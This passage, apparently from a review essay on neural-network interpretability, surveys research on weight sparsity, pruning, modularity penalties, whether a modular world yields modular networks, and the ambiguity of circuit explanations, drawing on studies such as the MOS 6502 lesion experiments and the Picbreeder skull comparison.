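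Describing each weight can still add detail to a description of a neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate descriptions of those weights show that some respond to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run, as well as to train, than dense ones. One of the researchers later called this figure pessimistic, because they had concentrated on making the method work and hadn't tried very hard to make it efficient. But the paper also says that such models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers explains why they accepted this "terrible cost". If most weights are exactly zero,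 researchers can be sure that the connections between parts really are sparse, with no interference weights to filter out.

Reducing the number of nonzero weights gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a leading model this way, but hope for an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, or for sparse models that cover only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

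Researchers can study a dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that convert the activations of one into those of the other before each attention step and each MLP. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that a mixture of layers from the two models still predicts text as the dense one does. Gao and colleagues tested this on a four-layer dense model. They found the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and converted the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make it treat a line beginning with "return" as one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. Both edits steered the dense model in the intended direction, but two edits don't show that the sparse circuit matches the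 dense one step by step.

Dense models may already be easier to understand than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with their MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

Training a dense model normally and deleting most of its weights afterwards would take much less compute than training a sparse model from the start, but it doesn't seem to simplify the computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer and compared the circuits it used to recognise 100 kinds of object. Zhang measured how modular the weights were by the difference in n-cut between the network and shuffled copies of it.

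| Share of weights removed | Modularity of the weights | Average circuit, as a share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% |

The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits contained slightly more nodes than before pruning. Zhang had taken precautions against the problems Drori found, for example by limiting how much the remaining activations could grow after a deletion.

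The circuits also mattered to the model's behavior. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Putting back only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%.

Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity if the constraint is applied during training, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. This would explain why the language models and the vision models gave such different results, but nobody has tested it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

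### Do imposed modules specialise?

A different constraint allows dense connections within groups of neurons but discourages connections between groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured this by *clusterability*:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if the groups are completely separate, and about 1/k if the weights are unrelated to a division into k equal groups. When the researchers divided an ordinary image classifier into two groups, the best clusters they found had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Filan and colleagues also found weak clusters in other networks.

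They then trained networks to minimise

error on the task − λC

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on separate groups. They divided the neurons into four groups arbitrarily before training. This is reasonable because neurons have no fixed roles at that point, so one division into equal groups is as good as another.

In the eight-weight network, the penalty could make an existing separation visible in the weights without reducing performance. With one neuron from each layer in each group, both of the network's matrices have a C of 0.5. The version with W₁ as the identity and W₂ = diag(2, 3) computes the same function, but both matrices have a C of 1. Something similar may be possible in larger networks, since Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided into separate groups.

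However, the groups were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks. In image classifiers, groups specialised in particular classes with or without the penalty. For example, in one classifier trained with it, one group could recognise trucks without the others, and the network could not recognise trucks without that group. In a Gemma language model fine-tuned on chemistry problems, the groups hardly specialised with or without the penalty, and the version without it performed better. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a group usually couldn't make a correct prediction by itself.

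The penalty did make the image classifier's circuits smaller, so someone tracing a computation inside one group has fewer connections to check. But they can't assume that the group has a single, clear function.

The amount of separation may be part of the problem. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, the preprint of Béna and Goodman's work on networks with two halves, describes a task that gave each half a reason to specialise. Each half had 100 neurons and saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each half therefore needed to know only whether the other half's digit was even, which is one bit of information.

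The researchers varied the number of connections between the halves from one in each direction to all 10,000. They then measured how well each half could identify its own digit and the other half's:

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

If a half identifies its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, its specialisation is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. To measure these accuracies, the study passed each half's activations through a bottleneck of five neurons and retrained only the final step. Without the bottleneck, even random networks carried enough information about the image for a retrained final step to succeed. The study also used two other measures, one based on weight masks and one on whether a half's activations changed when only the other digit did.

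By the accuracy and activation measures, the halves began to specialise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present, or fewer than 100 in each direction. At that point Q was above 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. The measure based on masks rose more gradually but also stayed fairly low until only about 11% of the connections were left. A network can therefore have very modular wiring while each half still carries information about both digits. A hundred connections can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the training discouraged the halves from using them. In the published version of the study, Béna and Goodman add that specialisation also depends on tight limits on the network's resources and changes over time as information moves between the halves.

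*Connection-length penalties* can produce this kind of extreme separation gradually. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every neuron a position on a plane and made long connections more expensive. Leaving out a constant, the penalty for a weight w between neurons a distance d apart is

log(d × |w| + 1)

With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.10 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.69 at a distance of 1. The logarithm also makes the penalty lower for a few strong connections than for many weak ones with the same total weight. At a distance of 1, the penalty is 1.10 for a single weight of 2 and 1.39 for two weights of 1. During training, the researchers periodically swapped the positions of neurons when this reduced the total penalty, so that neurons with strong connections could move closer together.

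They used this on small networks that learned by trial and error to move around a grid. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its inputs included the coordinates of goals and obstacles. As the penalty increased, the network split into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down. In a three-dimensional grid, a third module appeared. Editing the weights of particular modules before running the network confirmed what each module did.

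These modules had functions, unlike most of those that Golechha and colleagues produced. One likely reason is that the grid tasks were already divided by direction, with different input numbers and actions for each. Another is that strong penalties left no connections between the modules in two of the three environments, so neither module could affect the other's actions. In the third environment, the task was to reach a particular key, and both modules still used the input that identified it.

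The penalty also moderately reduced the networks' success rate. As the penalty increased, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. Their simpler structure therefore came partly from not using information useful for the task.

### Guessing the right structure

Wentworth, who argued that labels make other kinds of model look more readable than they are, also doubts that researchers can get interpretable networks by choosing a better architecture or penalty. He thinks the world divides naturally into parts, and so does a network trained on it, but researchers have to discover those parts before they can design for them. He compares designing first to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city, then trying to correct the map, still without looking.

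Decision trees are his example of a failed guess. A small tree is easy to read, but the large collections of trees used in the 2000s were about as hard to interpret as neural networks, and they performed poorly by today's standards. He agrees that the world is sparse in some sense, but using a sparsity penalty also requires deciding which numbers should be sparse and how to measure sparsity. If one of those decisions is wrong, researchers get a result they can't interpret, and they can't tell from it what to change.

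One of the sparse-transformer researchers replied that crude guesses have already worked. Autoencoders assume only that few features are active at once, and the features they find seem closer to the right concepts than neurons do. Also requiring sparse connections made circuits even simpler. On this view, researchers can add one constraint at a time and see whether the network becomes easier to understand.

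The bracket circuit supports this reply. It revealed a mistake in the full model that researchers might not otherwise have looked for, so a constraint can be useful without being exactly right. But the feedback is less reliable than the reply suggests. Setting deleted nodes to zero made Drori's circuits smaller and probably less faithful. Raising clusterability, even to 1, did not make groups specialise. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at the score would have thought the method was improving.

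The right parts can be hard to guess. For example, a biologist in the same discussion had trained a language model on DNA, with an activation function designed to make neurons interpretable, and hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known patterns of 22 base pairs. Instead, the model had a group of neurons for each pattern, and each neuron responded at a single position in it. Many neurons were easy to interpret afterwards, but the biologist could not have predicted what they would represent.

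Another commenter described a trade-off in which weak pressure towards interpretability leaves the network about as messy as before, while strong pressure removes the flexibility that makes deep learning work. The experiments with two halves fit the first claim, since removing 90% of the connections between the halves changed little. The inefficiency of sparse transformers fits the second.

The trade-off isn't universal, though. The transformer for modular addition became completely modular and still solved its task, and the grid networks lost only some of their performance. Wider sparse models were both more capable and easier to interpret than narrower ones with the same number of nonzero weights. The commenter also argued that a constraint hurts only when it conflicts with the structure the network needs, and that the right one might even improve performance. By that standard, weight sparsity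 is not yet the right constraint for language, because sparse models need much more compute to reach the same ability.

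## Is the world modular, and does that make networks modular?

Nobody would need special constraints if ordinary training already produced networks with separate parts. One reason to expect this, mentioned earlier, is that the world itself is modular. The argument has three steps:

1. The world consists of nearly independent parts.
2. A network that predicts the world well has to keep track of those parts.
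3. Training prefers networks whose own parts match them.

The third step is the hardest to defend, but the first two are also weaker than they sound.

### Nearly independent parts

The classic case for the first step is Simon's *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He calls a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room.

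Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Let the rate of heat exchange be 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between cubicles in different rooms. Solving the heat equations gives

difference between cubicles in one room ∝ e^(−2.02t)

difference between the two rooms' averages ∝ e^(−0.04t)

The first difference halves every 21 minutes and the second every 17 hours. We can therefore predict each room's temperatures fairly well over a few minutes while ignoring the other room, and over a few days we need only each room's average temperature. Simon holds that nearly decomposable systems behave like this, with parts that are roughly independent in the short run and affect each other only through aggregates in the long run.

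Very few conceivable systems have this property, so we need a reason to expect it in nature. Simon explains it with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus adds one part after another until the watch is finished. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten units at a time. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus completes an attempt with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, while Hora completes a unit with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times as long, with an expected 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora. Either figure supports the conclusion that complex things have time to form when they form from stable smaller things.

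Simon recognised some of the argument's limits. Consumers, for example, interact strongly with most other parts of an economy. He also suggested that complex systems without a hierarchy might exist but escape our notice because we couldn't understand them. *Complex systems* (2011) adds that trade unions and business lobbies have large effects on politics without being part of the state, and that they also act in other systems. So the world is modular to some extent, but the boundaries between modules depend on the timescale and the question being asked.

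### Small networks for structured functions

The second step has some mathematics behind it. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls a function *compositionally sparse* if it is a composition of simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, however many inputs the whole function has. With eight inputs, one such function is

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

Mhaskar and Poggio showed how much this structure can save. Suppose we want to approximate a function of n variables to within an error ε, and the function has smoothness m, which is roughly the number of times we can differentiate it. Leaving out constants, a network with one hidden layer needs about

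ε^(−n/m) units

in general, while a deep network whose connections follow the tree above needs about

(n − 1) · ε^(−2/m) units

With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000,000 units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one.

We could store the function as a table. With m = 1, an error of 0.1 requires about ten values of each input, so a table for all eight inputs requires 10⁸ entries. A table for each of the seven two-input functions requires only 10², or 700 in total. If the functions are smoother, we can interpolate between fewer entries. With m = 2, the single large table requires 10,000 entries and the seven small ones require 70 in total.

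These bounds show that a compact network with this structure exists, but not that training will find it. Poggio notes that gradient descent often needs a large, dense network to find the sparse solution.

The bounds also don't determine which structure a network would find. If f is the sum of its eight inputs, 135,135 different trees of pairwise additions give the same answer, and a network could use any of them, or a mixture. To predict accurately with a limited number of parameters, a network must exploit some structure in its task, but not necessarily the one a person would choose.

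Poggio makes the much broader claim that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. This is because any fast program is a series of operations on a few bits at a time, so we can unfold it into a circuit of small steps. But this makes the property too common to support the argument about modules. A cryptographic hash function is also a fast series of small steps, and its designers made sure that changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits. It is compositional but has no nearly independent parts that would help someone predict its output.

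Poggio also predicts that if transformers compute compositionally sparse functions, it should be possible to delete most of the weights in their MLPs with little loss of accuracy. He cites evidence that up to 99% can be deleted in some cases. The prediction is testable, but it doesn't follow from the function's sparsity alone, as the dense eight-weight network shows. Even successful pruning may not reveal simple parts, as with the vision transformers described earlier.

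### Goals that change

The third step requires training to favour modular networks over others that perform equally well. Biologists faced the same problem before interpretability researchers did, because evolution also selects for performance, yet organisms have fairly separate organs and metabolic pathways.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed an answer based on simulated evolution. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains that simulations with a constant goal usually produce non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance and make it less modular. But when the goal keeps changing and each new goal combines the same sub-goals differently, the networks evolve a module for each sub-goal. Biologists call such goals *modularly varying goals*.

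For example, a circuit might have to detect when exactly one of A and B is on *and* exactly one of C and D is on. If the "and" later becomes an "or", a circuit with one module for each pair only has to change its last step, while a circuit that mixes all four inputs from the start may have to change almost everything.

A smaller example shows how variation can select a modular solution. A linear network should copy two signals, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Its four weights are

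y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ and y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

If both signals are always 1, any weights with a + b = 1 and c + d = 1 work. Gradient descent starting from zero sets all four weights to ½, which mixes the signals completely. If the signals are sometimes 1 and −1 instead, the weights must also satisfy a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. Only the modular solution, a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, works in both situations, so a network that has to switch quickly between them benefits from being close to it.

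*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) mathematically analyses a simple model of modularly varying goals. The analysis suggests why modules emerge so quickly, and why evolution can be much faster when goals change than when they stay constant.

Changing goals don't always make networks more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of gene networks with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target changed. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that goals needn't vary over time, because modules can also evolve when one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity without disturbing an old one. Some evidence suggests that bacteria in more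 variable environments have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions it.

Neural networks are usually trained on a constant goal, such as predicting the next token. Text recombines the same sub-tasks in many ways, which might favour modularity even without a changing goal. In the copying example, training on both situations at once would produce the modular weights just as well as alternating between them. But that network has only one layer, so its function determines its weights. In a deeper network, many sets of weights compute the same function, and training on more combinations needn't favour the modular ones. The clustering experiments described earlier are discouraging, since training on a mixture of two unrelated visual tasks did not produce especially clusterable networks.

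### What a connection costs

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed a simpler cause. Nerve fibres take up space and energy in animals, so evolution should favour networks that need few connections. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, tested this idea further in simulations. Networks did not become hierarchical without a penalty on connections, even when their task was hierarchical. When connections were penalised, the networks became both modular and hierarchical, performed better and adapted faster to new tasks.

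Without a cost, the structure of the task was not enough to make the networks modular, which is direct evidence against the simplest form of the third step.

Most training of neural networks does penalise large weights, so it may seem that they already pay for their connections. But the form of the penalty matters. Consider the copying network again, while both signals are still always 1 and the modular and mixed weights work equally well:

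| What the penalty counts | Modular weights (1, 0, 0, 1) | Mixed weights (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 1 |

A penalty on the number of connections favours the modular solution, but weight decay, the most common penalty, is based on the sum of squared weights and here favours the mixed one. Biological and artificial networks may therefore be under opposite pressures, even though both penalise connections in some sense.

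### When mixing saves energy

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when the best representation is modular, for one simple kind of network. It takes in several quantities s₁, s₂ and so on, represents them with a larger number of neurons, and has to recover them perfectly from those neurons. Everything is linear, but no neuron may have a negative activation. Among all the networks that manage this, the best has the lowest value of

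average squared activation + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Dorrell and colleagues call the representation modular if each neuron depends on at most one quantity, and mixed otherwise.

The difference comes from the requirement that activations can't be negative. A neuron that carries w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ needs an added constant just large enough to keep it from falling below zero, and that constant uses energy on every input. If s₁ and s₂ can both be very low at once, a mixed neuron needs a large constant. If they can't, it may need a smaller constant than two separate neurons would.

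To state the condition, subtract the average from each quantity and, if necessary, reverse its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. With two quantities, the best representation is modular if and only if

(min of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ · average(s₁s₂) > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The left side is the cost of mixing and the right side is the cost of keeping the quantities separate, without the terms they share. With more quantities, the condition has a term for each one and for each pair. If it fails for even one choice of weights, the best representation is at least partly mixed. The value of λ makes no difference.

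Two examples show why the title contrasts range with independence. In the first, s₁ and s₂ are each 1 or −1, and they are equal 95% of the time. Their correlation is 0.9, but all four combinations occur. With weights of 1 and −1, the left side of the inequality is (−2)² − 2 × 0.9 = 2.2 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. The inequality also holds for all other nonzero weights, so the best representation is modular.

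Second, let (s₁, s₂) be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), with equal probability. The two quantities are uncorrelated, but they are never extreme at the same time. With weights of 1 and 1, the left side is (−1)² + 0 = 1 and the right side is still 2, so mixing is more efficient.

In general, the representation is modular whenever every pair of quantities can take all combinations of their extreme values, however strongly the two are correlated. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the representation can stay modular when the data are missing small corners of that range. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which deleting a single point changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

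They then tested the idea on networks the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, a nonlinear network was given an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. Different neurons came to represent the two answers only when the network had ReLU and penalties on activations and weights. Neurons mixed the two answers when the researchers removed extreme combinations from the training data, but not when they removed the combinations along the diagonal. Other kinds of network showed the same pattern, including one trained on realistic images.

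Recurrent networks that produced two waves also behaved as predicted. If the second wave has twice the frequency of the first, it is always at its maximum when the first is at its maximum or minimum. Some extreme combinations therefore never occur, and the networks mixed the two waves. If the ratio of their frequencies is irrational, all combinations come arbitrarily close to occurring, and the networks kept the waves separate.

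The theory may also explain why two animal experiments gave conflicting results. When researchers added rewards, the neurons that represent an animal's location continued to represent only location in one experiment, but their responses shifted towards the rewards in the other. Dorrell and colleagues point out that all combinations of location and reward were possible in the first experiment but not in the second.

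They also describe how researchers can see mixing where there is none. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked only one. But to someone who didn't know about the third object, the neurons tracking it would seem to respond to a mixture of the other two. The same mistake is possible in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the quantities it represents.

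The theorem is the most precise account so far of when a modular world produces modular networks, and it replaces "the world has separate parts" with a condition on the data. But its assumptions don't match language models well. It assumes more neurons than quantities, whereas superposition involves more features than neurons. It also requires perfect reconstruction, and when Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this, the best representation ignored very rare combinations. Unlike in the theorem, activations in a language model's residual stream can be negative, and training doesn't usually penalise their size. The theorem also concerns single neurons, so a representation it counts as mixed could still be modular along directions that don't align with single neurons.

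### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known challenge to the third step. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so researchers can run it on every position and draw any neuron's response as an image.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation with small random changes to the networks that produced them. The network's picture was a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to copy the picture.

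The copy's image looked the same, but the network worked very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, while nothing in the copy was symmetric before the final layer. The Picbreeder network also had separate neurons corresponding to features such as the eyes and mouth. Varying single weights in it opened the mouth or made an eye wink, whereas every weight the researchers varied in the copy only distorted the picture.

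Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation *fractured*, because the network represents one idea several times in unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The two separate adders described earlier are a milder case, fractured but hardly entangled. The researchers suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it may limit their ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

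The comparison shows that training can miss a compact, reusable structure even when one exists. A symmetric picture has the form g(|x|, y), so a network can compute |x| once and use the same g for both sides. But nothing rewards it for doing so when it can learn each side separately.

But the copy was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so there were no new cases where a general rule would have helped. Training on many different skulls might make symmetry worth learning, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment. The Picbreeder network also had an advantage, because people chose its ancestors over many generations. A network whose picture changes in appealing ways is more likely to have descendants, so people's choices may have selected for well-organised networks as well as attractive pictures.

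The problem may come from the path to the solution rather than from gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, but nothing in a search aimed directly at the final picture favors learning symmetry first.

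The copy might look orderly in other directions, as the eight-weight network does. Kumar and colleagues answer that many of the copy's neurons show fine patterns unlike any part of a skull, and that it stayed disordered under principal component analysis, a standard way to choose new directions. The second result is weak evidence, since principal components are only one choice of directions. In a better test, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes the neurons, they changed all the weights together along random directions. The copy lost its structure, while the Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways.

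The evidence about large models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These failures are consistent with separate mechanisms for the same task, but they could have other causes. Later models often no longer make such mistakes, and GPT-4 got the animals right. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may remain even when the errors disappear, as it does in the skull. That is true, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires examining the mechanisms.

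*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a general reason why good performance is weak evidence about a network's internal structure. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. Training compares outputs on observed data, so it can't distinguish between them unless something else favours one.

Gradient descent doesn't always entangle things, however. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compared two recurrent networks that gathered evidence about two hidden quantities. One had all its weights trained, while the other kept random internal connections and had only its input and output weights trained. After a single observation, both networks' estimates kept the quantities separate. By the last observation, the partly trained network had mixed them, but the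 fully trained one had not. This shows that training more of the weights can lead to better separation, though the evidence is about the networks' estimates, not their mechanisms.

### Skills that share neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested the third step on a task designed to have separate parts. A network receives a string of bits and has to classify the number of ones in a particular group as odd or even. Control bits specify which group to count. If several control bits are on, the network has to count the ones in all their groups together.

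Their first result supports Simon's argument about stable parts. They trained 40 networks on four small tasks, each involving four bits, along with a combined task involving all 16 bits. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone did. The networks that also trained on the small tasks could learn those first and build on them, much as Hora built his watches from stable subassemblies.

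This shows that training can build a complex skill from simpler ones, but not that unrelated skills end up in separate parts of a network. To test that, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on six groups of three bits. One combined task used the first three groups and the other used the last three, so the two tasks shared no relevant bits. The trained networks were densely connected, without any obvious division.

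The researchers then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first of the two combined tasks, and briefly retrained the network on that task. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the first task, the network could often still do the second to some extent. The overlap between the two tasks depended strongly on the random starting weights, even when the tasks, architecture and training method were the same. In some networks, the tasks were separate enough that this procedure removed the second one completely.

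We might expect overlap here because the two combined tasks were never switched on together and shared a single output. If each task's answer counts as 1 or −1 when the task is on and 0 when it is off, the possible combinations are the same four points for which Dorrell and colleagues' condition favours mixing. Their theorem doesn't cover this network, but adding examples that require both answers at once, with a separate output for each, would be a good test of whether the same principle applies.

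An additional penalty separated the tasks. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the first task while penalising

sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

Two neurons with one weight of 1 each incur a total penalty of 2, while one neuron with both weights incurs √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours concentrating a skill in fewer neurons and reducing the other neurons' weights towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the first task, and they could not recover the second task. This fits the evolutionary simulations, in which the task could be divided into parts, but the networks separated those parts only when connections were penalised.

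They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting randomly chosen components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, targeted deletion should have worked better.

That result is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance from gradients, and these estimates agreed only moderately with the effects of removing neurons. Retraining may also have repaired any damage from random deletion. They didn't check whether the pruned models had lost their other abilities, and the experiment can't rule out that Python has its own subspace.

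## Is a modular explanation the right one to look for?

The best explanation of a network depends partly on what people want the explanation for, so it may not be modular even if the network is, or vice versa. A gas consists of separate molecules, for example, but temperature and pressure explain its behaviour better than any list of molecules. Conversely, an accountant can usefully explain a company's profits department by department even if the departments share so many staff that closing one would disrupt the rest.

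Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers to clarify their concepts and examine their assumptions about explanation. The preference for modular explanations is a good assumption to examine first.

### What separate parts are good for

People can check a modular explanation one part at a time. Suppose a system has ten parts with ten possible states each. If the parts don't affect each other, 100 tests cover everything. If they interact only in pairs, there are 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 tests. If any combination might matter, it takes 10¹⁰ tests. Most of the reduction in tests comes from knowing which parts don't interact, so a list of parts without that information is much less useful.

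Parts also make a network easier to edit. Researchers changed one subcomponent of a language model by hand, and the model began to complete emoticons differently. Understanding a part can help predict how a network will behave on new inputs. Researchers who found that a sparse transformer detects nested lists by averaging could predict that it would fail on long lists, which they could not have done from a table of its past answers.

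Parameter decomposition, as Bushnaq and colleagues present it, also assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If a layer needed the whole of a dense matrix on every input, many ways of splitting the matrix would do equally well, as with any mechanism that is always in use. The method would still return a list of pieces, but probably a different list for each random starting point. A stronger penalty on importance would shorten the list only by discarding pieces that the layer needs, which would reduce accuracy.

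In the small language model, the average token needed only 2.1% of the subcomponents, which suggests that the assumption is at least partly right. But the subcomponents differed from run to run, and keeping only the important ones reduced accuracy. These results could reflect flaws in the method, or some of the computation may not divide in this way.

### A chip with known modules

People who look for modules may find the wrong ones. We can test how easily this happens on a system whose real modules we already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used neuroscience methods to study a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Its 3,510 transistors form modules such as registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed every connection, so Jonas and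 Kording could simulate it exactly while it started up three video games.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered only for some games. Some stopped only Donkey Kong and others stopped only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation, the standard evidence for functional modules. Yet the chip has no Donkey Kong module, because its transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and each game happens to need a slightly different set of them.

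Other methods also produced plausible results that explained little:

| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections (in an earlier study) | There are several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to particular levels of brightness | The examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
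| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | In the game Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results, doesn't affect the registers | It does |
| Summarising all the activity with six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Those signals are real, but they don't show how the chip processes information |

Engineers understand this chip through its modules and know where each one is and how its outputs depend on its inputs, so none of this counts against modular explanations. But the study is a reason not to assume that lesions and activity patterns will reveal such modules, even when researchers can measure everything and run any experiment they like.

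Much of the trouble came from choosing games as the behaviours to study. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so no game corresponds to a module. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they look for the part of a language model that writes Python, because writing Python may also use many functions at once, unlike a simple operation such as adding two numbers.

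The study is limited because Jonas and Kording applied classic methods in a basic way, and because a processor differs from a brain in many respects. A processor also differs from a trained network, which no engineer laid out in blocks. But Jonas and Kording reasonably suggest testing new methods on systems like this chip before trusting them on systems that nobody understands.

### Many explanations of one network

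Even a small network can have thousands of explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer by themselves. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

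They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers replaced the values of those steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

A neuron whose activation is a + b can be described in two ways. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", or AND if we count only those above 1.5. Either description can work if other neurons supply the information it leaves out.

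Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

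These counts depend on fairly lenient standards. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers with everything else removed, and as we saw, circuits that the full network doesn't use can meet this standard. Requiring circuits to work with any combination of the other parts left in would probably exclude many of the circuits counted. Restricting the descriptions to logic gates also created some of the ambiguity, because "this neuron adds its inputs" is more accurate than either OR or AND.

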